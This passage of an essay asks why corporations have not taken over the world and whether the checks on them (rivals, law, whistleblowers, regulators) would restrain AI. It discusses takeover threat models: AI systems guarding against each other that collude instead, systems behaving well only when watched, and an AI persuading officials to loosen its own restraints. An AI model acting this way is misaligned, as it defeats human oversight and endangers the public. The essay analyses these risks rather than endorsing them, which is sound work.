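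The objection seems right about harm, as China's famine shows. Efficiency matters more when somebody is resisting. If outsiders can see a better strategy than the one an organization is following, they can exploit its mistakes, which they couldn't do against an efficient opponent. So inefficiency helps to explain why companies often lose, but it doesn't make them harmless to people who can't fight back.

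### Experiments on groups

Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for about a century. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects seven of their studies and finds that groups mostly do better. How much better depends on how the group combines its members' work.

The simplest way for a group to outperform its members is to average their guesses. Gordon (1924) asked people to estimate an object's weight and found that a group's average was more accurate than individual guesses, and that larger groups did better than smaller ones. This works because random errors cancel. If everyone's error has the same typical size and the errors are independent, the average of a hundred guesses has a tenth of the error of one. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the object looks heavier than it is, the average's error stays above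 about 71 percent of one person's, however large the group. Averaging also works only for quantities, so a team can't use it to combine two chess moves.

Groups can also catch their members' mistakes. Shaw (1932) gave logic and word problems to individuals and to groups of four. On the problems that anyone solved, groups succeeded much more often than individuals. Two problems went unsolved, but even on those, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and someone other than the person who made the suggestion usually spotted the error.

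Other results were less favorable to groups. In Taylor and Faust (1952), groups of four did no better than pairs at a version of twenty questions. Thorndike (1938) found that groups were better than individuals at solving crossword puzzles but not at making them. Making a crossword is hard to divide up because every word constrains the others, and the same is probably true of devising a strategy. Woolley and colleagues (2010) found that groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others, and that this had more to do with how well the members coordinated than with their average or highest intelligence.

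These were small groups working on puzzles for a short time, so they are weak evidence about Boeing. The best-known test of a large group is a chess game played over the internet in 1999. Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, played against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries who chose each move by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

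Both Arbital and Miles use this game as evidence that people can't add up their strategic ability, but the details of the game make the World look stronger than that suggests. Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game, and he admitted afterward that he had been reading the team's public discussions. Organization made a large difference. Three years earlier another champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters. This time the organizers recruited four young experts to recommend moves, and one of them, 15-year-old Irina Krush, kept a constantly updated record of everyone's suggestions and the replies that refuted them. Her tenth move was new to recorded chess and gave Kasparov serious trouble. The voters then followed her advice on every move up to the fiftieth.

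The World lost because of how it chose between suggested moves. Computers later established that the position after 50 moves was a theoretical draw. On move 54 Étienne Bacrot, another of the experts, recommended a move that would have held the draw, but the voters preferred Krush's suggestion, which lost.

So the World played far better than most of its members could have, and perhaps better than any of them. It may have come close to Kasparov's level, with some help from chess programs and a group of Russian grandmasters. But 50,000 people did not produce anything like a superhuman player.

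### The best of a thousand ideas

Miles made a simple model of why adding people helps so little with this kind of task. Suppose the quality of one person's idea follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so that about two thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. Each of the n people on a team suggests one idea, and the team uses the best. Its expected quality is

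100 + 20 × E(n)

where E(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. E(2) is about 0.56, E(100) is 2.51 and E(1,000) is 3.24. Two people can therefore expect a best idea of about 111, a hundred people 150, and a thousand people 165. (Miles's own figures, given aloud in a video, were about 107, 125 and 135. Those would fit a standard deviation of between 10 and 12, not 20.)

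Even on the worst day in a hundred, the best idea from a team of a thousand scores about 152, which one person would reach only about once in 200 attempts. But the returns from adding people diminish quickly. The team's advantage over one person is 65 points, and doubling that advantage would take more than 12 billion people, more than are alive.

By comparison, a single mind whose ordinary ideas score 165 would match the team of a thousand with each thought. If it had a thousand independent thoughts, it could expect the best to score about 230, slightly higher than the best idea of the whole human race.

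The model overstates the advantage of real teams in two ways, as Miles pointed out. First, it treats people's ideas as independent. Colleagues often have the same training and blind spots, so if one of them misunderstands a problem, the others probably do too. If the ideas have a correlation of 0.5, half of the variance in their quality is shared by everyone, and the team can't improve that half by choosing among ideas. The team's advantage is therefore multiplied by √0.5, or about 0.71. The best idea from a thousand people then has an expected quality of about 146, no better than the best from 56 people who think independently.

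Somebody also has to know which idea is best. Suppose a manager picks the idea that seems best to her, but her impression of each idea is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20. Her errors also multiply the advantage by 0.71. With both these errors and correlated ideas, the thousand people get only 126.

| People on the team | Independent ideas, perfect judge | Correlated ideas or imperfect judge | Both problems |
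|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 111 | 108 | 105 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 | 113 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 | 126 |
| 8 billion | 228 | 191 | 152 |

A manager who makes random errors will at least choose a brilliant idea some of the time. Miles was more concerned about ideas that look bad to everyone. In the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move looked like a mistake to expert commentators, but it more or less won the game. Miles argued that a company playing Go would never have made that move. Its leaders would have rejected it even if somebody had suggested it, so a company's strategy can't be much better than what its leaders can recognize.

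This limit is more serious when ideas are harder to check. Anyone can see that a rocket has exploded, but predicting from the blueprints that it will explode takes nearly as much skill as designing one that won't. Companies can get around the problem by trying ideas out when failure would do little harm, but no one can test a merger or a war this way.

Phil Goetz, who had earlier compared corporations to unfriendly AI, thought the history of science showed this limit. Under *Superintelligence 5* he wrote that he had counted significant advances on four different lists, and that the number per scientist had fallen by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists had probably grown by about as much, so the total number of advances had hardly changed. He blamed limited recognition, since a field can pay attention to only so many papers, however many people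 write them. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said that each experiment in the field had to be much harder than the last, and doubted that science would keep up its present pace if we cut it back to its size in the 1700s. Goetz's count fits either explanation, but it may also reflect how the lists were made, if their compilers tend to pick a similar number of advances from every period.

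The diminishing returns in Miles's model also depend heavily on the bell curve, which makes extraordinary ideas extremely rare. The value of ideas may be much more lopsided, as wealth is. Under one common distribution of this kind, making a team a hundred times larger would make its best idea about ten times as valuable. Large companies would then gain much more from their size than the table suggests, at least when they can tell which ideas are good. Drug companies and venture capital funds seem to work on roughly this principle, paying for many failures to get one great success. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why a thousand people can't play chess at a superhuman level than for setting a limit on what an organization can discover.

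### Throughput and latency

A group can be fast in two senses. Throughput is how much work a system finishes in a given time, and latency is how long one piece of work takes from start to finish. Miles illustrates the difference with two ways to send a large file. A dial-up internet connection delivers the first part almost at once but takes a very long time to deliver the whole file, while a disk in the mail takes days to arrive but delivers everything together. Companies are like the disk. They can process a huge number of insurance claims in a week, but they can't process any single claim faster than the people handling it can work.

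*Superintelligence 5* uses shoplifting to show how companies can react quickly by planning ahead. If someone steals chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can try to stop the thief immediately. The employee reacts no faster than any other person would, and the company as a whole has not considered this particular theft. But Target decided months or years earlier where to put staff and what they should do about thieves. An organization can respond quickly and intelligently to events it has prepared for, but it has to hold meetings to decide how to respond to new ones.

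Adding people can reduce latency, but only up to a point. The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave the standard formula in 1967. If a fraction p of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job gets done faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, and 10 of those days are spent on steps that each depend on the one before. Nine people could finish in 20 days and ninety people in 11. Even a million people would need slightly more than 10 days, so hiring cannot make a project more than ten times as fast when a tenth of the work is serial.

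This limit applies to a job of fixed size. If the ninety people spend the full 100 days on a bigger project, they can finish 10 days of serial work and 8,100 days of divisible work, about 81 times as much as one person would in that time. That is why companies tend to be better at taking on more work than at finishing a given job sooner.

Software that works faster than a person speeds up the serial steps too. Working alone, a program ten times as fast as a human at everything would finish the 100-day project in 10 days, slightly sooner than the million people. Ninety copies of it would need a little over one day. Miles thinks even governments can sometimes keep up with companies in large part because companies are slow. He adds that nobody has yet dealt with a general intelligence that had both high throughput and low latency.

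But Amdahl's formula also applies to machines. If a tenth of a project consists of waiting for concrete to set, crops to grow or patients to recover, then even an infinitely fast AI can't make it more than ten times as fast. A scheme to seize power would presumably include some such waiting, for equipment to arrive or for people to make up their minds. How much waiting it would include is one of the main points of disagreement about how suddenly an AI could take control. Activities that already happen entirely inside computers would involve the least.

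### A market faster than its traders

Financial trading is one of those activities, as the events of May 6, 2010, showed. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account. At 2:32 p.m., with markets already unsettled, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

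At first, other programs bought what the selling program sold, but then they began trading with each other. According to the official report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second) traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, yet ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. These trades counted as volume, so the selling program's rule allowed it to sell even faster.

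By 2:45:28 the orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1 percent of what they had been that morning. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate on behalf of the exchange, described a fall of 12.75 points, more than 1 percent, in about half a second. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price of E-minis steadied and soon began to recover. Many shares kept falling, and some traded at least 60 percent above or below their prices of a few minutes earlier. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

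Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade to show that the high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash in the same way as in the three days before it. The market as a whole therefore seems to have produced a crash that hardly anyone wanted while these traders' programs worked as usual.

Much shorter crashes are common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for cases in which a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 percent, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520. One crash lasted 25 milliseconds, which is too short for anyone to intervene, since a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice that her king is in checkmate. The statistical pattern of these events changes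 as their duration falls below about a second, and for crashes the change begins at around 650 milliseconds. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as the point at which people drop out and only machines compete in the market.

They explain the change with a model in which traders choose strategies by looking at the last m price movements, each either up or down. The model has 2^(m+1) strategies. Very fast programs have to be simple and can't consider much history, so m is small. If m is 3, a thousand traders must share only 16 strategies, about 62 traders to each. Traders who use the same strategy all buy or sell at once. The size of price swings therefore grows in proportion to the number of traders, but only with its square root when there are more strategies than traders. Ten times as many traders would make the swings ten times as large in the crowded market, compared with about three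 times as large in the other. The same effect makes a team's ideas worse when its members think alike.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out a lot. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which extends this kind of research to 2014 and 2021, mentions that human traders' behavior might also set off such events. But it agrees that these events happen too quickly for people to step in and calm the market.

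The flash crash partly supports the claim that slowness keeps institutions under control. Once people had handed the trading over to machines, they couldn't supervise it as it happened, but they could still control it by planning ahead, as Target does with its thieves. Someone at the exchange had foreseen that prices might run away and had installed a machine to pause trading, and regulators added more safeguards after the crash. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a new rule that halted trading in any share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Such safeguards work as long as people can guess what kind of thing will go wrong and the system does nothing to get around them. The trading programs did nothing to get around the exchange's pause because they had no information about it.

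### AI and the limits on groups

AI systems don't share the limits that hold groups of people back. *Superintelligence 5* lists the advantages Bostrom expected digital minds to have. Their components can be ten million times faster than neurons, though this doesn't mean a program thinks ten million times faster, since one thought may take a great many steps. Developers can edit a program without destroying it, and run as many copies as they have computers for. The owner of a capable AI system can therefore get another one by paying for chips and electricity, whereas a company that wants a second Einstein has to find one.

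Current AI systems can already be copied and run quickly, and they have started to exceed groups of people in quality as well. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The conjecture was one of several problems AI settled that year that mathematicians had long failed to solve.

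The unit distance result shows that, in one field, there are systems of the kind Grace asked for, which outperform large organized groups. Mathematicians are loosely organized, but there are many of them, and they had eighty years to think about this problem. We can't tell from the result whether the model has better ideas than mathematicians on average or can simply try far more of them, but the difference hardly matters for Grace's point.

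More importantly, mathematicians could check the answer. Experts can establish that a proof is right even if they could never have found it, which they could not do for AlphaGo's 37th move. Business and military strategies can't be proved right in this way, and it is also harder to train an AI system on tasks where nobody can tell whether it did well. So AI may overtake organizations in mathematics some time before it does in strategy, which matters more to the risk of a takeover.

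Wei Dai, a computer scientist, has argued that AI could also remove the main limit on the size of companies. Large firms have many advantages over small ones, but coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees and eventually outweigh the benefits of growing. Ten people form 45 pairs and a thousand people form 499,500, and any pair may misunderstand each other or want different things. Managers compete for promotion, departments hide information, and the firm has to pay people to watch other people. AI workers that all had the same goal, such as copies of one system that served a single owner, would have no reason to deceive or compete with each other. A company staffed by them could grow far larger than any today and perhaps take over a whole economy.

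This goes further than Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument that AI will help headquarters use local knowledge, since it concerns what workers want as well as what they know. If Wei Dai is right, the history of companies is a poor guide to organizations made of AI, because the conflicting interests that keep companies inefficient would mostly disappear. Some coordination problems would remain even without those conflicts. A planner whose factory managers were perfectly loyal would still face Shalizi's problem of computing a plan for millions of products, and loyal AI copies would still need time to tell each other what they had found.

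Copying also has a disadvantage, because copies of one system are likely to have similar ideas and make the same mistakes. In Miles's model, if their ideas had a correlation of 0.9, the best of a thousand would be only about 20 points better than the average one, the same gain as from four independent thinkers. The average may already be very high, and the owner can make the copies think less alike by giving them different instructions and information. An owner who wanted fully independent ideas would have to run several different systems, which might not all have the same goals.

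## Rivals, law and the people inside

Another possible reason companies haven't taken over the world, besides limited ability, is that others would stop them. As Arbital points out, a company has to deal with competitors of its own size, alliances bigger than itself, governments, the public, and trading partners it depends on. The people in these groups think as fast as the company's staff and at least as well. Writers on AI call such a world multipolar, meaning that many actors hold power and none can ignore the rest.

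If this explanation is right, a company that escaped its surroundings could become dangerous without becoming any more capable.

### What holds a company back

Rivals mainly protect against a takeover, because anyone who wants to seize everything has to take it from others who want to keep it. If a firm with a tenth of an industry tries to crush the rest, its rivals have a reason to combine against it. Rivals are much less help when the harm falls on third parties. Two steel mills that pour smoke over the same town have no conflict with each other over it. Competition can make the harm worse if a mill that pays for filters loses customers to one that doesn't.

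Law and public opinion are supposed to deal with harm of that kind. A fine deters a company only if the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain. Suppose a company can save $10 million by dumping waste, and inspectors catch one offender in three. A fine of $20 million then costs an average of $6.7 million, so dumping is still profitable. The fine has to exceed $30 million for obeying to be the better choice. Public opinion can add to the cost if customers and recruits hear about the dumping and go elsewhere.

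Courts can also punish managers personally, so a crime that would profit the company may still be a terrible choice for everyone in a position to commit it. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a company that assassinates a rival's chief executive. The shareholders would get much of the benefit, while the people who arranged the murder would risk prison.

Finally, a company's staff, owners and customers have to live with the effects of what it does. Companies rarely act against the personal interests of all their executives, employees and shareholders at once, though Arbital concedes that a board of directors might somehow end up destroying everyone, including the directors. This self-interest protects humanity fairly well against harm that would reach everybody soon, but it does less for people who live far away or who will be alive after the present managers have retired.

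### How people fill the gaps in a goal

The people in a company also restrain it by interpreting their instructions sensibly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goals that programmers give AI systems with the contracts that employers give people. An ideal contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one because people can't foresee everything, spelling out what they do foresee takes time, and courts can't verify some of what matters, such as how hard someone tried. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

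Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. When somebody later leaves a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because its reward doesn't depend on vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows her employer might charge her for the damage or fire her, and that she would feel ashamed. Lawyers say such a contract has implied terms, which courts and customs supply.

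A general rule such as "disturb as little as possible" can't replace this kind of judgment. If the boxes contain equipment for badly injured patients and there is no time to go around, the worker should knock over the vase. But the vase may be sacred to the patients, who believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. A person who knows the community can often work out what to do, and can ask if she isn't sure.

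Something similar happens when a company's official goal is profit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss Google's photo-tagging software, which had labeled pictures of black people as gorillas. Google had reason to care because its employees and shareholders have ethical views of their own, and because it could lose users, advertisers and recruits. None of these concerns was part of the software's task of matching labels to pictures.

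This partly answers Grace, who noted that one could give a company or an AI system the same dangerous goal of maximizing revenue. The people who carry out the goal in a company add most of what it leaves out, while an AI system might do exactly what the goal specifies.

But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say the worker's common sense is about which actions her community will punish. She walks around the vase if she expects people to object to her breaking it, and otherwise she may not bother. Human judgment therefore mostly protects people whose disapproval matters to whoever is acting. The English hospital managers who put trolleys in hallways and called them beds presumably knew what patients wanted, but their careers depended on the figures.

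### Who exposes fraud

People inside an institution can also refuse to go along with it, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, or tell outsiders what it is doing. His case alone can't show how often this happens. Corporate fraud offers better evidence, because a large fraud is hard to carry out without several employees knowing.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud*, examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies with assets of more than $750 million. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits between 1996 and 2004, excluding those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower.

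In 64 cases the company's own management revealed the problem, usually after a change of leadership or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17 percent of the rest, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13 percent, and auditors about 10 percent. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices this kind of fraud, exposed 7 percent. These shares may understate the role of employees, since some journalists could have had secret tips from inside the company.

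Of the employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82 percent said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Many told reporters they wouldn't do it again. Dyck and colleagues find it surprising that any employees speak up at all.

Money seems to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under a federal law, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. The law covers much of health care because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how heavily the government regulates each industry and how many layers of management its firms have. Frivolous lawsuits were no more common in health care, so the rewards don't seem to have encouraged false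 accusations.

All of these frauds came to light, so they can't show how many stay hidden. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated that number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. About a fifth of large American public companies had been Andersen's clients. After the Enron scandal they all had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched their accounts for signs of fraud. The researchers looked only at frauds that had started before the scandal, so the extra attention couldn't have deterred them.

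Their method needs two assumptions. One is that Andersen's clients had been no more likely to commit fraud than other companies, and eight different measures from 1998 to 2000 support this. The other is that the extra attention exposed every fraud among them. If so, the share of frauds that normally come to light is

(share of other companies exposed) / (share of Andersen's former clients exposed)

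For example, if investigators expose fraud at 3 percent of Andersen's former clients but at only 1 percent of other companies, people normally discover one fraud in three. If investigators missed some frauds despite the extra attention, the true detection rate is even lower.

The researchers' best estimate is about one in three, with a plausible range of 24 to 45 percent. They conclude that about 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, and that 41 percent misreport their accounts in ways that go beyond clerical error. They estimate that fraud destroys 1.6 percent of these companies' share value each year, or $830 billion in 2021. Nearly all of these cases settle out of court, so "fraud" here means alleged fraud.

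These results suggest that employees are a weak check on their own companies. In most cases, those who knew something either said nothing or were ignored. The check is also slow, since every fraud in the data had already happened by the time anyone exposed it. That delay is acceptable for crimes that courts can punish afterward, but it would make the check useless against an irreversible disaster.

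The evidence may also understate how often insiders resist. Neither study could include the frauds that never began because an accountant refused to sign. Employees can keep quiet about false accounts without much danger to themselves, whereas a plan to kill everyone would include them and their families, so far more people would presumably object.

Dyck and colleagues also point out that managers who own few of their company's shares may commit fraud to enrich themselves even when it costs the company more than it gains. This gap between a company's interests and its managers' protects the rival's chief executive in Arbital's example, but it is also a common reason for fraud.

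### The East India Company

The East India Company shows what a corporation can do when most of these checks fail. In 1600 Elizabeth I gave a group of London merchants the sole right among her subjects to trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. For a century and a half the Company was mainly a trading business, and for much of that time the Mughal Empire was strong enough to restrain it. In the 1680s the Company went to war with the empire, lost, and had to ask the emperor's pardon and pay a fine.

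The Mughal Empire broke up in the eighteenth century. In 1757 the East India Company's commander Robert Clive conspired with leading men of Bengal and overthrew its ruler. Eight years later the Company obtained the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighboring regions, which together had more people than Britain. No rival in Bengal could now resist it. Orders from London took about six months to arrive, and Indians had no vote in the Parliament that had authority over the Company.

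Its employees didn't restrain it either. Most earned small salaries and had gone to India to get rich through private trade and gifts, then return home. The community whose disapproval mattered to them, in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's terms, was largely other people doing the same thing. Individuals were rarely punished. In 1773 the House of Commons found that Clive had acquired £234,000 after his victory, but also resolved that he had done his country great service.

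When the rains failed in 1769, the Company kept collecting taxes and gave the starving very little relief. Warren Hastings, who became governor of Bengal in 1772, reported to the directors that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, yet the Company had collected more in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine. His fraction implies about ten million deaths, though some modern historians put the toll at a fifth of that or less. As in China two centuries later, a distant authority took food or money from people who no longer had enough, but in Bengal that authority was a company with shareholders.

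The East India Company did not single-mindedly maximize profit. Its directors often opposed wars in India because of the expense, but its officers fought them anyway. By 1772 the Company couldn't pay its debts. Employees pursuing their own fortunes carried out much of the conquest, so the people inside the Company made it more aggressive than its owners wanted.

The debts gave Parliament a chance to control the Company. In 1773 it lent the Company £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act, which named a governor-general and council, set up a court of royal judges in Calcutta and barred officials from accepting gifts. The act didn't work well, so in 1784 Parliament created a Board of Control, through which ministers could overrule the directors on politics, war and taxes. The Commons then impeached Hastings for misconduct, but the Lords acquitted him after a seven-year trial. Parliament ended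 the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and made it stop trading altogether in 1833. In 1857 much of the Company's own army in northern India rebelled, and the next year Parliament transferred its territories to the Crown.

Regaining control therefore took 85 years. It was possible because the Company always depended on Britain. The Company needed Parliament to renew its charter, its directors and shareholders lived within reach of British courts, and its officers wanted to retire to respectable lives in the country. The people of Bengal had no such power over it. Famine in India continued after the Crown took over, and millions of people died in the famine of 1876–78.

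The Company's history supports the view that checks matter more than ability. Its officers could do far more after the Mughal Empire fell apart, though they were no cleverer than before. But like China's planners, the Company had a reason to want most of the people it ruled alive, because its income came from their taxes and trade.

### How institutions loosen their own checks

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to oversee. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation and then shape it to their own advantage. They have an advantage over customers because each firm has more at stake. Suppose a rule costs each of ten million customers $3 a year and brings five firms $6 million each. Hardly any customer will spend an afternoon fighting over $3, but each firm can afford to hire lobbyists.

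In 1695 a parliamentary inquiry found that the East India Company's annual spending on gifts to powerful people had risen from about £1,200 in the 1680s to nearly £90,000 in 1693, when it was seeking a new charter. In the next century, men who had made fortunes in the company's service bought seats in the House of Commons.

An industry can capture its regulators without bribing them, because they may rely on it for information or hope to work in it later. Auditors are in a particularly awkward position because the company they inspect is also their client. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with about 15 percent when somebody else exposed it.

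Checks on companies often loosen in quiet times and tighten after a disaster. After Enron, American regulators gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and Congress took the choice of auditor away from management. The share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6 to 24 percent. Parliament likewise acted against the East India Company only after the famine and the threat of bankruptcy. This pattern is tolerable as long as people can still respond afterward.

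### Whether the same checks would bind AI

Whether rivals would restrain an AI system depends partly on how quickly one system could get ahead. Arbital describes a leading AI project two months ahead of the next when its system starts improving itself. If the system thinks, say, a thousand times faster than people, those two months give it more than 160 years of thinking time. It might use that time to find a way to destroy its rivals, and then it would not need to bargain with them. The chance of such a sudden jump limits how much rivals and laws can reassure us.

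If AI progress is gradual, many AI systems will exist at once, and people can use some of them to watch the others, much as soldiers keep each other in check. But if AI improves faster than people learn to manage it, safety will depend increasingly on the systems doing the watching, and nobody knows yet how well that will work. Researchers are trying several methods, such as having two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

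Advertising illustrates the uncertainty. Companies may one day have superhumanly persuasive AI systems, while customers have systems that block manipulative advertisements and write honest reviews. The two might balance each other, or everyone might sooner or later come across something persuasive enough to do permanent damage.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, objects that defense fails altogether if the defenders are misaligned too. In the worst version of the scenario, the United States and China each rely on an AI system to guard against the other's, and the two systems make a deal instead. The possibility of such deals makes it unclear whether developers should want more cooperative systems, since a system that cooperates readily with people may do the same with other AI systems.

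The personal checks are harder to transfer to AI. A court can fine or imprison the people who own a system, but prison would deter the system itself only if its goals gave it a reason to avoid confinement. It also has no family and doesn't need breathable air. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building a substitute for guilt, in which a system predicts which actions a community would condemn and counts that condemnation against them. Today's language models can usually predict that people would object to a robot breaking a vase, but it is harder to ensure that the models give that objection enough weight when nobody is watching.

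Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the important checks on AI lie outside the machine and will stay there. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but gradual. In their view, AI does good or harm when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it, and companies, professions and governments can intervene at many steps in between. They think that controlling AI without fully aligning it is possible and not especially hard. Operators can test a system before using it, monitor it afterward, and give it access only to what its task requires.

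Narayanan and Kapoor cite about 50 uses of software to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this largely to caution, since complex systems can fail in ways that testing didn't reveal. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

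The AI Futures Project replies that these examples come from the most careful institutions, whereas the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but in one survey 76 percent of doctors were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Many of these doctors and lawyers hadn't waited for their employers' approval. The laboratories that build AI are also among its keenest users, and few regulations limit their own use of it.

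These surveys show that individuals can get around an institution's caution, but not that the institution has given up control. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides what to prescribe. This human check weakens if software also makes the decision.

The two sides also disagree about how well testing works. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that takes instructions too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The AI Futures Project answers with the case of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. In July 2025, after an update that told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company soon took it offline, then brought it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions. The problem got through testing, but monitoring caught it because the behavior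 was obvious. The case is less reassuring about a system that behaves well whenever people are watching.

The AI Futures Project thinks the right comparison for such a system is with espionage. A spy agency needs secure computers, but it also has to make sure that its own staff aren't working for the enemy, because password policies can't protect it from disloyal insiders. The group agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability, mainly because it gives people time to find something better.

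Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a system can't overcome outside limits by improving its own design. This is true of some limits. Better programming doesn't make concrete set faster, and American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone knows the delay is costly. But the AI Futures Project expects a laboratory with a superintelligent system to use it on outside limits too, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. Companies have influenced officials for more than 300 years with only human lobbyists. Laws and regulators are therefore much less secure limits than chemistry, and a system that could persuade people, or pay others to persuade them, might loosen its own restraints much as the East India Company did.

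Despite these disagreements, both sides want AI companies to disclose more about their systems and report serious incidents, and want the law to protect employees who speak out. The fraud research suggests that protection alone may not be enough. Congress strengthened protection for corporate whistleblowers in 2002. Dyck and colleagues found no effect on how often employees came forward, though their data ended only two years later. The rewards available in health care seem to have had more effect.

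## What happens when software takes people's places

Employees can refuse an order, expose a fraud or interpret an instruction sensibly only while an institution employs them. Being useful to an institution also gives people outside it some protection. Companies want their labor and money, and governments want their taxes and cooperation, so both have reasons to keep people alive and reasonably content even if nobody in charge cares about them. If software can do the work instead, those reasons weaken, and a company or a state could become much more dangerous without changing its goals.

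Grace asks why corporations haven't destroyed the world. If the reason is that they consist of people and depend on people, we can infer little from their record about companies that do neither.

### From the ascended economy to slow failure

Scott Alexander described an extreme version of this in *Ascended Economy?*, published on Slate Star Codex in 2016. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders want a comfortable retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company pursues profit, but everyone involved wants the profit for something else.

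Suppose the company then replaces the inventor with a design program, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program that runs businesses. Each change makes it more profitable. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the company starts making batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep building mines, roads and factories indefinitely without benefiting anyone.

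Alexander wasn't sure how such an economy could arise, since companies need customers. A firm that turns steel into mining robots and a firm that uses those robots to produce steel could trade with each other forever. But the first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on, so nobody has a reason to finance a closed loop on purpose. He also thought people would always be the "stockholders of last resort", though he added a question mark.

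The remaining possibility was accidents. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the nearest human customer, and each serves its customer slightly imperfectly, the errors accumulate. For example, if each company preserved 98 percent of what its customer wanted, about 13 percent would remain after all hundred steps.

One of Alexander's readers doubted that anyone could automate the consumer. The reader argued that even if nearly everybody lost their jobs, the few million people who owned the first AI systems would still be extremely rich customers. This is a reasonable objection to the idea of a closed loop with no human consumers, but it offers little reassurance to the other eight billion people.

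Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought superintelligence would arrive before anyone could build a whole economy around automated companies. His more practical worry was about regulation. Today a government can arrest a company's managers, and some of its employees have scruples. An automated taxi service could run by paying anyone who lent it computing power. It would have no managers to arrest and only the scruples somebody had programmed into it, so controlling such companies would become the same problem as aligning AI.

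In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe he thought more likely than a malicious machine taking its makers by surprise. In the first part of his story, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. For a while they notice when a proxy target (a measurable quantity pursued in place of what they want) leads them astray, and they improve it or add rules. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for anyone to correct, and large attempts at reform run into millions of automated systems pursuing simple goals.

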